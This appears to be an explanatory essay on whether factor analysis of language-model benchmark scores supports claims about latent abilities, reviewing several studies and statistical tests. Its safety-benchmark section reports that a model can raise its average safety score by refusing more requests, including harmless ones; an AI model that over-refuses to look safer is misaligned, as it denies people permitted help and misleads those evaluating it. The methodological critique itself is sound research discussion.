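# When does factor analysis of AI outputs justify claims about latent abilities?

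## What does it mean to infer a latent ability from test scores?

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measured variables with a smaller number of unmeasured ones. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century for human mental tests. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with much the same reasoning. They give many models many tests, find that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and infer an ability that explains the scores. Such an ability is *latent*, meaning that no one observes it directly. The evidence for it is the scores it supposedly produces on several tests.

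For AI models, the tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. For example, they report a good score on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". This also matters outside research. A high benchmark score is only useful to people who want a system to do their taxes if it indicates how well the system can do them. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and lists benchmarks as one way to identify them.

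### From a table of scores to correlations

Factor analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark (or per test question). Some of these tables are large, such as Kearns's, which covers 4,395 models and 19 tasks. The correlation between two columns measures how strongly models that score relatively high in one also score relatively high in the other.

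Suppose four models score 45, 55, 65 and 75 per cent on benchmark A, and 43, 47, 41 and 69 per cent on benchmark B. The averages are 60 and 50, so the deviations from average are −15, −5, 5 and 15 on A, and −7, −3, −9 and 19 on B. The products of each model's two deviations add up to 360, and the squared deviations add up to 500 on each benchmark. The correlation is the sum of products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, 360 / √(500 × 500), or 0.72.

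Four models would be far too few for a real study, but they are enough to show that a correlation describes a set of models, not any single model, and can depend heavily on which models are included. If we add a fifth, weak model that scores 20 on A and 15 on B, the correlation rises from 0.72 to 0.91, although the other four models have not changed. Psychologists usually try to sample from a population of people, and Kearns doubts that language models form a population in that sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change so fast that a factor found one year may not appear the next. Models also have known design parameters, above all their size, that raise most scores together.

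### The common factor model

The usual model for explaining a table of correlations is

x = Λf + e

and it applies to each AI model separately. Here x is the list of the model's scores, one per benchmark, each expressed as a deviation from the average. The list f is shorter and holds the model's values on the common factors, the unmeasured variables that several tests share. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings, with one row per test and one column per factor, and a loading states how strongly a test responds to a factor. Whatever the factors leave over goes into e. That includes plain noise, but also anything peculiar to one benchmark, such as an odd answer format that trips some models up.

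Nobody sees f, so nobody can check the equation one model at a time. The equation does have consequences for the whole table, though. Assume that the leftovers are unrelated to the factors, multiply x by its own transpose, and average over models. The cross terms vanish, and the covariance matrix of the scores comes out as

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ (phi) holds the variances and covariances of the factors and Ψ (psi) those of the leftovers. In the standard model Ψ has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This is the assumption of local independence: hold the factors fixed, and the tests no longer correlate. All the covariation between tests must then pass through ΛΦΛᵀ.

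Suppose four benchmarks test mathematics (A), coding (B), science (C) and reading comprehension (D), and all four load on a single factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, each loading is the correlation between that benchmark and the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For A and B, that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

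| Benchmark | Loading | Variance left over | Correlation with B | with C | with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mathematics) | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B (coding) | 0.8 | 0.36 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C (science) | 0.7 | 0.51 | | | 0.42 |
| D (reading) | 0.6 | 0.64 | | | |

A researcher starts with the six correlations and has to work out the four loadings. With one factor, the product of A's correlations with B and C, divided by the correlation between B and C, equals the square of A's loading, because the loadings of B and C cancel. Here, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so A's loading is 0.9. The same calculation with D in place of C also gives 0.81. The two results could have differed, because some sets of six correlations can't be produced by any four loadings, so data can contradict the model. Correlations from real scores never match this exactly, so software looks for the loadings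 that come closest to reproducing them.

Models with two or more factors have a further difficulty, because infinitely many sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well. For example, if one factor stands for mathematics and another for language, an analyst can replace them with "overall level" and "mathematics minus language" and adjust Λ and Φ so that the product ΛΦΛᵀ stays the same. Analysts therefore choose a set by convention, which can be sensible but isn't determined by the scores. They usually prefer a set in which each test loads heavily on only a few factors.

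### Factors and principal components

Many studies of AI models use principal component analysis, and people often interpret its output as though it came from a factor model. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. The method assumes no latent variable, and every score matrix has principal components, even one whose columns are unrelated.

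In the four-benchmark example, the first principal component correlates 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73 with A, B, C and D, and it accounts for 67 per cent of the total variance. The common factor accounts for 57.5 per cent, the mean of its squared loadings. The component's share is larger because it includes some of the variance specific to each test. The component also reproduces the correlations between benchmarks badly. For example, the product of its correlations with C and D is 0.58, but the two benchmarks correlate at 0.42.

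According to Kearns, principal component analysis, read as a model of common factors, sets e to zero in the equation above. It therefore treats every quirk of wording or format as if it were part of a capability. With dozens of highly correlated benchmarks, the two methods can give very similar numbers, which probably explains why people swap one for the other. But in the factor model the scores depend on f, whereas the analyst computes a component from the scores, so the component cannot have produced them.

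### Where the method came from

The idea of a common factor dates from 1904, when the British psychologist Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell apart musical tones, shades of light and weights. At one preparatory school, he calculated the correlations among classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music. All were positive, a pattern later called a positive manifold, and they ranged from 0.83 for classics and French to 0.40 for pitch discrimination and music. The subjects also ranked in nearly the same order by their correlation with any other subject, with classics highest. A single influence that affected each subject to a different degree would produce such an order.

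Spearman was careful at first. He wrote that a correlation beyond chance indicates "something common" to the two series, which might be of almost any kind. Two men's fortunes, for example, will rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock. He put off all questions about the psychological nature of this common something. He then corrected his correlations, including those from 24 children at the village school, for errors of measurement, and found that whatever the school subjects and ratings shared coincided almost perfectly with whatever the sensory tests shared. Fourteen pages after his careful start, he concluded that "there really exists a something", which he provisionally named General Intelligence.

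### Four claims of rising strength

Several different claims lie between Spearman's cautious remark and his conclusion, and studies of AI models also shift from one to another. It helps to distinguish four of them.

The weakest claim is the descriptive one that the scores covary. In the example, the six correlations range from 0.42 to 0.72 among the models in the table. To support this claim, a researcher needs to test enough models to rule out chance and state clearly which models they were. A summary such as "one factor accounts for 57.5 per cent of the variance" goes slightly further because it uses a statistical model to describe the scores, but it need not imply anything about what the AI models can do.

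A predictive claim is that a few numbers computed from some scores can forecast others. Suppose someone has results for A, B and C and wants to predict D. The best weighted combination of the three correlates with D at 0.56, and a plain average correlates with it at 0.55. Someone could therefore forecast D almost as well without any concept of latent variables, so a successful forecast of this kind is weak evidence that they exist. Prediction is still useful because running benchmarks costs money.

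A measurement claim gives a factor a name, such as "reasoning" or "general capability". The loadings in Λ do not supply that name. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical psychologist who gives people seven tests and finds that vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities share one large factor, while reaction time and other simple tasks do not. He concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then he learns that a test in which people arrange blocks, with instructions given in mime, also loads heavily on the factor, and he has to reconsider. The correlations among the original tests were correct, but his name for the factor was wrong.

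Naming a factor after a specific ability requires evidence for that ability in particular. Kearns argues that if two benchmarks measure mathematical ability, they should correlate with each other more than with a geography quiz, because otherwise they might measure nothing narrower than performance on benchmarks. This test is easy to misread. In the running example, a single factor generates every number in the table. Mathematics still correlates more with coding (0.72) than with reading (0.54), because coding has a higher loading on that factor, and a reader could mistake the difference for a sign of a shared technical skill.

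AI researchers often name what a test measures without defining it. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that roughly half test abstract phenomena such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition. Only about half come with a justification for the claim that they measure what they should.

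The strongest claim is causal: each model has some amount of the named ability, and that amount produces its scores. If this is right, an intervention that raises the ability should raise all the scores that depend on it, in rough proportion to their loadings. Neither the descriptive nor the predictive claim implies this. Scores on two tests can rise together because the same companies trained for both, much as Spearman's two investors grew rich together without sharing any talent for business.

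### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists have argued for seventy years about what justifies a measurement claim. The debate is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property people say it measures. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of construct validity for language models, which differ on how much of the causal claim a researcher has to establish.

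Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of laws that connect constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct is admissible only if at least some of its laws involve observables. Their example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. There is nothing to validate until someone interprets that correlation, for example by saying that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, and other correlations help decide between the two interpretations. The test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, as it would be expected to if it measured ambition. A good theory of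 anxiety has to predict where correlations are absent as well as where they appear.

In the same paper, Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to treat factors either as "real dimensions", which carries a substantial burden of proof, or as a convenient frame of reference that supports many inferences. They write that even a successful construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'"

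Samuel Messick began a different tradition in 1989, which Michael Kane later refined. Researchers in this tradition judge whether a particular interpretation or use of a score has enough support, and think it makes little sense to call a test valid in itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts Kane's version to machine learning as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that the measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, should imply the intended inference I. The researcher states the inference, lists the assumptions that would make it follow, collects evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

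Even a modest inference from test scores needs assumptions. A researcher can infer from a benchmark score how well a model would do on fresh questions of the same kind if the benchmark questions are independent of the model (it did not train on them), are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous. To conclude from benchmarks A to D that one model reasons better than another, the researcher must also assume, at least, that the four benchmarks cover what people mean by reasoning and that no shared quirk of format accounts for the differences. The formula is useful mainly because it makes people write these assumptions down. Freiesleben argues that it gives little help in saying what reasoning *is*, and Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network.

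The third account, from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), is that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat expands the mercury, regardless of how well its readings agree with those of other instruments. Validation should therefore study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's correlations with other attributes.

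Freiesleben thinks that this is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for one to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers have traced mechanisms inside models for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but in his view they have shown nothing as robust for reasoning. He prefers the network approach. Borsboom objects that networks give a word a meaning without showing that it refers to anything, and that few terms in psychology have enough laws around them to pick out one construct. Freiesleben answers that further tests of the same language model are easy to run, so networks for AI can be far richer than those for people. That is true, but it may help less than it seems to, because a hundred more tests that all load on one factor add very little to the meaning of "reasoning". The network needs tests that are uncorrelated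 where the theory predicts no correlation.

The accounts license the four claims as follows.

| Claim | Cronbach and Meehl: a network of laws | Messick and Kane: an argument for an interpretation | Borsboom: an existing cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Yes, and it needs no construct | Yes, given assumptions about sampling | Compatible, but irrelevant to validity |
| Predictive | Yes, and it needs no construct | Yes, given assumptions about sampling | Compatible, but irrelevant to validity |
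| Measurement | Yes, provisionally, if an explicit network survives its tests | Yes, if evidence supports every assumption; the theory of the ability must come from elsewhere | Only if the causal claim holds |
| Causal | As a hypothesis in the network, never as a proven fact | Only with separate evidence of a cause among the assumptions | Yes for differences between models; for each single model, disputed |

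The causal claim in the last cell contains two claims. One is about differences between models, and says that model P outscores model Q because P has more of the ability. The other is about what happens inside P. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015), a reply to Weinberger, describes a philosophical dispute about this distinction. Borsboom and two colleagues had argued in 2003 that standard latent variable models support a causal reading only between subjects. Differences in the latent variable may cause differences in scores even if the variable plays no causal role within any one individual. Weinberger objects that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must also be a cause within the subject.

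The more cautious reading is the natural one for the score matrix, because each model contributes one row and every correlation is computed across models. A factor can rank the models perfectly by their scores even if no single property inside a given model would raise all its scores when increased. Such a property may exist, but finding out requires changing a model and testing it again, and a table with one row per model doesn't include that experiment.

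## What have factor analyses of AI models found?

Since 2023, several research groups have collected AI models' benchmark scores and counted the factors in them. They agree that a few factors reproduce most of the correlations between benchmarks, but the best-known studies variously report one, two, three or eight. Some of this disagreement comes from the AI models, but a good deal of it comes from choices the researchers made before they saw any results.

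### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, carried out what they believed to be the first study of this kind. They took the scores of 29 language models from HELM, a public collection of tests. The oldest models were the GPT-3 series of 2020 and the newest came out in January 2023. HELM had 34 tasks, and the researchers kept 27, dropping tasks with missing scores, tasks without a clear cognitive basis and one near-duplicate. The remaining tasks mostly correlated positively, at 0.56 on average. (Ilić and Gignac later found an average of 0.73 on other tests, as Kearns reports.)

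Burnell and colleagues identified three factors using the Hull method, which balances how well a factor model fits against how complicated it is. Summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage loaded on the first factor, which they interpreted as comprehension. Tests of how well a model predicts the next word loaded on the second, language modelling, and mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles loaded on the third, reasoning. The three factors together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues concluded that language-model capabilities "are not monolithic". Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated positively with reasoning scores (0.44) and negatively with language modelling scores (−0.50), which is hard to explain if a single ability underlies all the results.

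The three-factor model fitted the data badly, though. Its comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one with no correlations at all, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit that should stay below about 0.06, was 0.26. The study's researchers had expected a poor fit because the sample was small, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and found almost the same three groups of tasks.

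That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both analyses used the same 29 models, and the results depend heavily on a few of them. In the published factor scores for reasoning, the two largest InstructGPT models score 3.58 and 3.11, and no other model scores above 1.04. Those two account for about 78 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores. The factor may therefore mostly reflect whatever distinguished OpenAI's two best models of 2022 from the other 27. The name "reasoning" also doesn't describe the factor well. Two tests of deductive reasoning load on it at only 0.40 and 0.28, while a test of spotting toxic comments, which the first author had labelled as comprehension, loads at 0.83.

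In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) ran a principal component analysis of benchmark scores for about 100 publicly available models. Three components carried about 97 per cent of the variance, and they interpreted these as general capability, reasoning and programming. They wanted to forecast performance on harder tasks from standard scores, which doesn't require a latent ability. Their 97 per cent isn't comparable with Burnell's 82, because the first figure describes components and the second describes common factors. They also used fewer than ten benchmarks, and with so few, three components will carry most of the variance in almost any table of scores. In the four-benchmark example, where there is only one factor, three components carry 93 per cent.

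### Eight factors, or one

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most factors. Maimon and colleagues ran 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks, averaged each score over three wordings of the prompt, and had another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, grade the open-ended answers. They estimated a common factor model and kept eight factors, which they call skills. Two language models suggested names for the factors, such as "General NLU" (natural-language understanding), "Domain QA" and "Grad-level reasoning", based on the tasks with the highest loadings. Maimon and colleagues say that they use "skill" descriptively and that eight is not the only correct number.

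The eight factors were fairly stable in the paper's own checks. Removing 30 per cent of the models at random rotated every factor by less than 14 degrees, and removing any single task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees, so the result doesn't depend on one benchmark. Still, some of the factors are weakly defined. The strongest loading on "Social / ethical judgment" is 0.38, so the factor accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance in its best test. The only other positive loading listed for it, 0.33, is for MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

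Maimon and colleagues also assume that the eight skills are uncorrelated, whereas Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate. Eight uncorrelated skills are compatible with a strong general factor, so finding them is not in itself evidence against a general ability. If every task depends on one general factor, a rotation to uncorrelated factors divides that general factor among them.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found such a factor. They took the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and used the same estimation method as Maimon and colleagues. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the one found in random data of the same size, kept one factor. It accounts for 75 per cent of the variance, and all ten benchmarks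 load highly on it, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

Haznitrama and colleagues call this "strong evidence" for a factor of general capability. They also treat it as a defect of the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure nearly the same thing are mostly redundant. The loadings fit both the claim about the models and the claim about the tests, and a table of correlations can't distinguish between them.

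### One scale for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the one-factor picture as its starting point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes it as a single number per model. No model has taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model gets nearly everything right, so a plain average would not do. Epoch instead assumes that the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

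score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope that says how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent and a model two units below it 12 per cent. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that come closest to all the known scores at once.

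This puts models on one scale even if they share no benchmark. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark. If other models were tested on both, their scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, and that determines the distance between the old model and the new one. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, so a model with an index of 150 is not twice as capable as one with 75.

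The most important assumption is that one number per model is enough. If model P has a higher capability than model Q, the formula predicts that P will beat Q on every benchmark. If P codes better and Q reads better, the formula can only treat the difference as error. The formula also gives each benchmark the same difficulty for every model, which is wrong if one company trained its model on the benchmark's questions. It also assumes a particular S-shaped curve, which determines which gaps between models count as equal. The result of Haznitrama and colleagues suggests that a single number is a decent approximation for the usual capability benchmarks, but it would fit some tests much better than others. In the four-benchmark example, the factor leaves unexplained 19 per cent of the variance in mathematics and 64 per cent in reading. The index can't count as evidence for a general factor, because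 its method would return one number per model for any set of scores.

### Safety benchmarks

A single scale does not fit the results of safety tests well. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 192 chat models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory applies the same S-shaped formula as the Epoch index to single questions. It calculates the probability of a good answer from the model's latent ability and the question's difficulty and slope. The researchers estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the eight ability estimates for each of the 134 models that had a valid score on every question.

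A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance but fitted the data badly. Two factors explained 69 per cent, and three explained 77 per cent with an acceptable fit (CFI = 0.97). The first of these three, "refusal strictness", is the clearest. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and the two benchmarks correlate at 0.89. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering requests that only sound harmful, and its correlations with the other two lie between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused every request would get full marks on the first two benchmarks and zero on the third, although a higher score is supposed to be better on all three.

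These eight benchmarks therefore show no positive manifold, and the data contain no general factor of safety on which all of them load positively. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a developer can raise the average safety score by making a model refuse more of everything, because more of the benchmarks reward refusal than penalize it. The three refusal benchmarks correlate with one another at −0.18 on average. After the researchers reversed the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation rose to 0.78.

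The other two factors rest on two benchmarks each. "Truthfulness", which is nearly unrelated to refusal strictness, combines TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. "Contextual harm" combines AdvBench and Health-ORSC. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, much like HarmBench, so one would expect it to belong with refusal strictness. But AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a program that matches text strings in the reply, while the other six use an AI judge or classifier. The factor could partly reflect how often models phrase their replies in the way the program looks for. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't raise this possibility, but they say that their factor names only summarise the loadings and that they can't clearly decide between two and three dimensions.

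*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, combines reasoning and safety tests. It covers 100 models whose parameters anyone can download and 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional version of item response theory to more than 34,000 individual questions. In this version, a model has several latent abilities, and each question can depend on any of them to a different degree. The analysis produced two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, without using information about which benchmark each question came from. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

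Most benchmarks correlate with the dimension that matches what they were designed to measure. For example, the reasoning benchmark MMLU-Pro correlates at 0.97 with the reasoning dimension. HarmBench correlates at −0.90 with the safety dimension, and the other jailbreak benchmarks have similar negative correlations. Ai2 doesn't explain the minus sign, but the direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary, so low values probably indicate safer behaviour here.

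BBQ, a test of social bias, is usually classed as a safety benchmark, but it correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. In earlier work by Burnell and colleagues, it had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, and in the study by Maimon and colleagues it groups with tests of logical entailment. Three groups using different models and methods thus found that BBQ behaves like a test of careful reading and inference, which may be a more reliable finding than any of the factor counts.

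### Why the number of factors differs

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Factor analysis; Hull method | 3 (82% of variance) | Capabilities are not monolithic |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 100 | Fewer than 10 benchmarks | Principal components | 3 components (about 97%) | A few dimensions support forecasts |
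| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis; eigenvalues above 1 and an 85% threshold | 8 | Many benchmarks overlap; skill profiles say more than averages |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis; parallel analysis | 1 (75%) | There is a general capability factor |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | Item response theory, then factor analysis; CFI and parallel analysis | 3 (77%) | No single safety ability; at least two |
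| Ai2 | 100 | 16 benchmarks, by question | Multidimensional item response theory | 2 | Benchmark scores mix reasoning and safety |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Varies | Many benchmarks | S-shaped curve for each benchmark | 1, by assumption | Models are comparable on one scale |

Part of the spread comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep. Most rules use eigenvalues. The eigenvalue of a principal component is the amount of variance it carries, in units of one standardised test. In the four-benchmark example, where a single factor produced every correlation, the eigenvalues are 2.69, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.27, which add up to four. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, so it correctly keeps one. Another common rule keeps factors until they cover 85 per cent of the variance. The first two cover only 82 per cent, so this rule keeps three.

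Maimon and colleagues relied on these two rules together. Kaiser's rule also keeps too many factors in a table of this size. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance, and the largest would exceed 3. If they had used parallel analysis, which corrects for this, they would probably have kept fewer than eight factors, given how low some of the loadings are.

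Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the number of factors in a single dataset depended on the method used to choose it. The CFI and one version of parallel analysis indicated three factors, while another version indicated two. The RMSEA kept improving with each added factor but never reached an acceptable value. When they analysed individual questions instead, the BIC, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. The fit to models held out of the estimation improved a great deal up to three dimensions and slightly more with a fourth. A form of parallel analysis on the questions gave an upper limit of 22. They took "at least two" as the robust conclusion, which seems right.

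Researchers can also find only factors that their tests share. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM contained four tests of it. If HELM had contained only one, the variance specific to that test would have been left unexplained, and if it had contained none, no one would have noticed that the factor was missing. A battery that covers a narrower range of abilities also tends to show finer divisions within that range. Ai2 found one safety dimension in a mixture of safety and reasoning tests, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who left out reasoning tests, found three.

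The same benchmark can load on different factors in different analyses. GPQA has the highest loading on the general factor in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis, which groups it with other difficult exams and coding tests. In Maimon and colleagues' analysis of 44 tasks, many of them easy ones such as judging whether a film review is positive, GPQA helps to define a separate factor for graduate-level reasoning. The single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found may also reflect a narrow choice of tests. They gave ten models a visual puzzle test, adapted from Raven's matrices, that involves completing a grid of shapes. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a reliable estimate, but if the correlation were as low in a larger sample, a battery with several such tests would need a second factor.

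The range of models also affects the results, especially the percentages. Suppose we add very weak and very strong models to the four-benchmark example until the factor's variance doubles, with everything else unchanged. The correlation between mathematics and coding rises from 0.72 to 0.84, and the factor's share of the variance rises from 57.5 to 72 per cent. A set of models more similar in strength would therefore give a lower figure than the 75 per cent that Haznitrama and colleagues report. A few unusual models can also produce a separate factor, as the two InstructGPT models may have done.

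Finally, the results depend on whether the columns of the matrix are benchmarks or single questions, because a benchmark total can combine several dimensions in one number. About half the questions in XSTest check whether a model refuses harmful requests and half check whether it answers harmless ones, and Ai2 found that the total correlates moderately with both of its dimensions. In HarmBench, requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics had much less to do with safety than the other requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which audits only HarmBench, compares a three-factor model with a seven-factor model and favours the three-factor model as simpler. HarmBench is a single column in the table that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed.

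Factor analysis of individual questions has its own problems. There are thousands of questions but rarely more than a few hundred models, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to estimate up to 25,000 parameters from 134 rows of data. Questions can also correlate for reasons unrelated to ability, such as sharing a passage or an answer format. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this local dependence in a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models. Each cluster of similar questions can then look like a small factor, so the number of apparent factors rises with the number of near-duplicates in the benchmark.

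## Which statistics only compare the data with chance?

Scores on unrelated benchmarks will still correlate a little in any finite set of AI models. Anyone interpreting a correlation first has to rule out chance, and several standard statistics in factor analysis do only that. These comparisons don't involve a latent variable. They support only the weakest of the four claims, that the scores covary, although researchers sometimes cite them for a stronger one.

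### Bartlett's test

The statistician Maurice Bartlett published his test of sphericity in 1950. Its null hypothesis is that every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of exactly zero in the population from which the models come. The test reduces the whole correlation matrix R to its determinant, |R|, which is 1 if all the correlations are zero and shrinks towards 0 as they grow. For n models and K benchmarks, the test statistic is

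χ² = −(n − 1 − (2K + 5)/6) × ln|R|

If the null hypothesis is true and the scores are roughly normal, this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K(K − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each pair of benchmarks. Researchers reject the null hypothesis if the number exceeds a threshold that chance alone would exceed only 5 per cent of the time.

In the four-benchmark example, |R| is 0.19, and the cut-off for six pairs is 12.6. If a real sample showed exactly these correlations, 11 models would be enough to reject the null hypothesis, with a statistic of 13.0.

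In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied the test to 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The test decisively rejected the null hypothesis, and Zhu counts this as a reason to think factor analysis is appropriate. But in a table of that size, the test would have rejected the null hypothesis even if every correlation had been only 0.17, and Zhu's average correlation is 0.79.

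### Shuffling the columns

Benchmark scores are often far from normally distributed, for example because many models have nearly full marks. A permutation test does not assume normality, because it makes chance data out of the real scores. The researcher shuffles each column of the score matrix separately, so every benchmark keeps the same scores, but a model's mathematics score is now paired with another model's coding score. The null hypothesis is that every ordering of a benchmark's scores across the models is equally likely, regardless of the scores on the other benchmarks. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled matrices in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real one.

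In the first worked example, the scores of four models on benchmarks A and B correlated at 0.72. There are 24 ways to assign the four B scores to the models, and four of them give a correlation of 0.72 or more. The p-value is therefore 4/24, or 0.17, so even this fairly strong correlation could easily be due to chance.

### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, applies the same idea to eigenvalues. The researcher ranks the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix from largest to smallest, then does the same for many tables of the same size with unrelated columns, made by shuffling the values within each real column or by drawing random numbers. This gives a chance distribution for the largest eigenvalue, another for the second largest, and so on. The researcher keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the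 largest chance eigenvalues, then compares the second eigenvalue with the second-largest chance eigenvalues, and stops at the first failure. Every comparison uses the null hypothesis that all the columns are unrelated, even after the first comparison has rejected it.

Zhu compared the data's eigenvalues with eigenvalues from random numbers. The first was 9.53, above the random 95th percentile of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below the corresponding 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

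Kaiser's rule, which keeps every eigenvalue above 1, is parallel analysis with an infinite number of models. If the benchmarks are unrelated and the sample is infinite, every eigenvalue is exactly 1. In a finite sample, the chance eigenvalues still average 1 but vary, so some are always larger. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed nine models' scores on six benchmarks, shuffling each column 10,000 times and using the 95th percentile of the resulting eigenvalues as the chance threshold. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, which passes Kaiser's rule but falls below the threshold of 1.92.

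Krakauer also reports a possible second factor, with an eigenvalue of 1.88, among the four newest models with complete scores on four benchmarks. That number can't be on the usual scale, where the four eigenvalues add up to 4, because the first component explains 64 per cent of the variance and leaves 1.44 for the other three combined. Even a second eigenvalue of 1.44 would be unremarkable, since four models can produce at most three eigenvalues above zero, and three that add up to 4 average 1.33. Krakauer does say that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and that the second factor is only a descriptive observation.

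### What a rejection leaves open

A formula from random-matrix theory makes it possible to estimate the chance threshold without a simulation. If the benchmarks are unrelated, the largest eigenvalue will be close to

(1 + √(K/n))²

provided that the table is large. For Zhu's 12 benchmarks and 96 rows, this gives 1.83, close to the simulated 1.79. It runs too high for very small tables. For Krakauer's six benchmarks and nine models, it gives 3.30, while the shuffled data gave 2.91.

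The chance threshold depends only on the ratio of benchmarks to models, and it falls towards 1 as the number of models grows. Suppose 4,000 independent models take five benchmarks and every correlation is only 0.05. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.20, and the threshold is about 1.07, so parallel analysis keeps the factor. Bartlett's test also rejects its null hypothesis, with a statistic of 91 against a cut-off of 18.3. Both methods correctly show that the correlations aren't zero, but a factor that accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance in each benchmark is a poor basis for a theory of machine intelligence.

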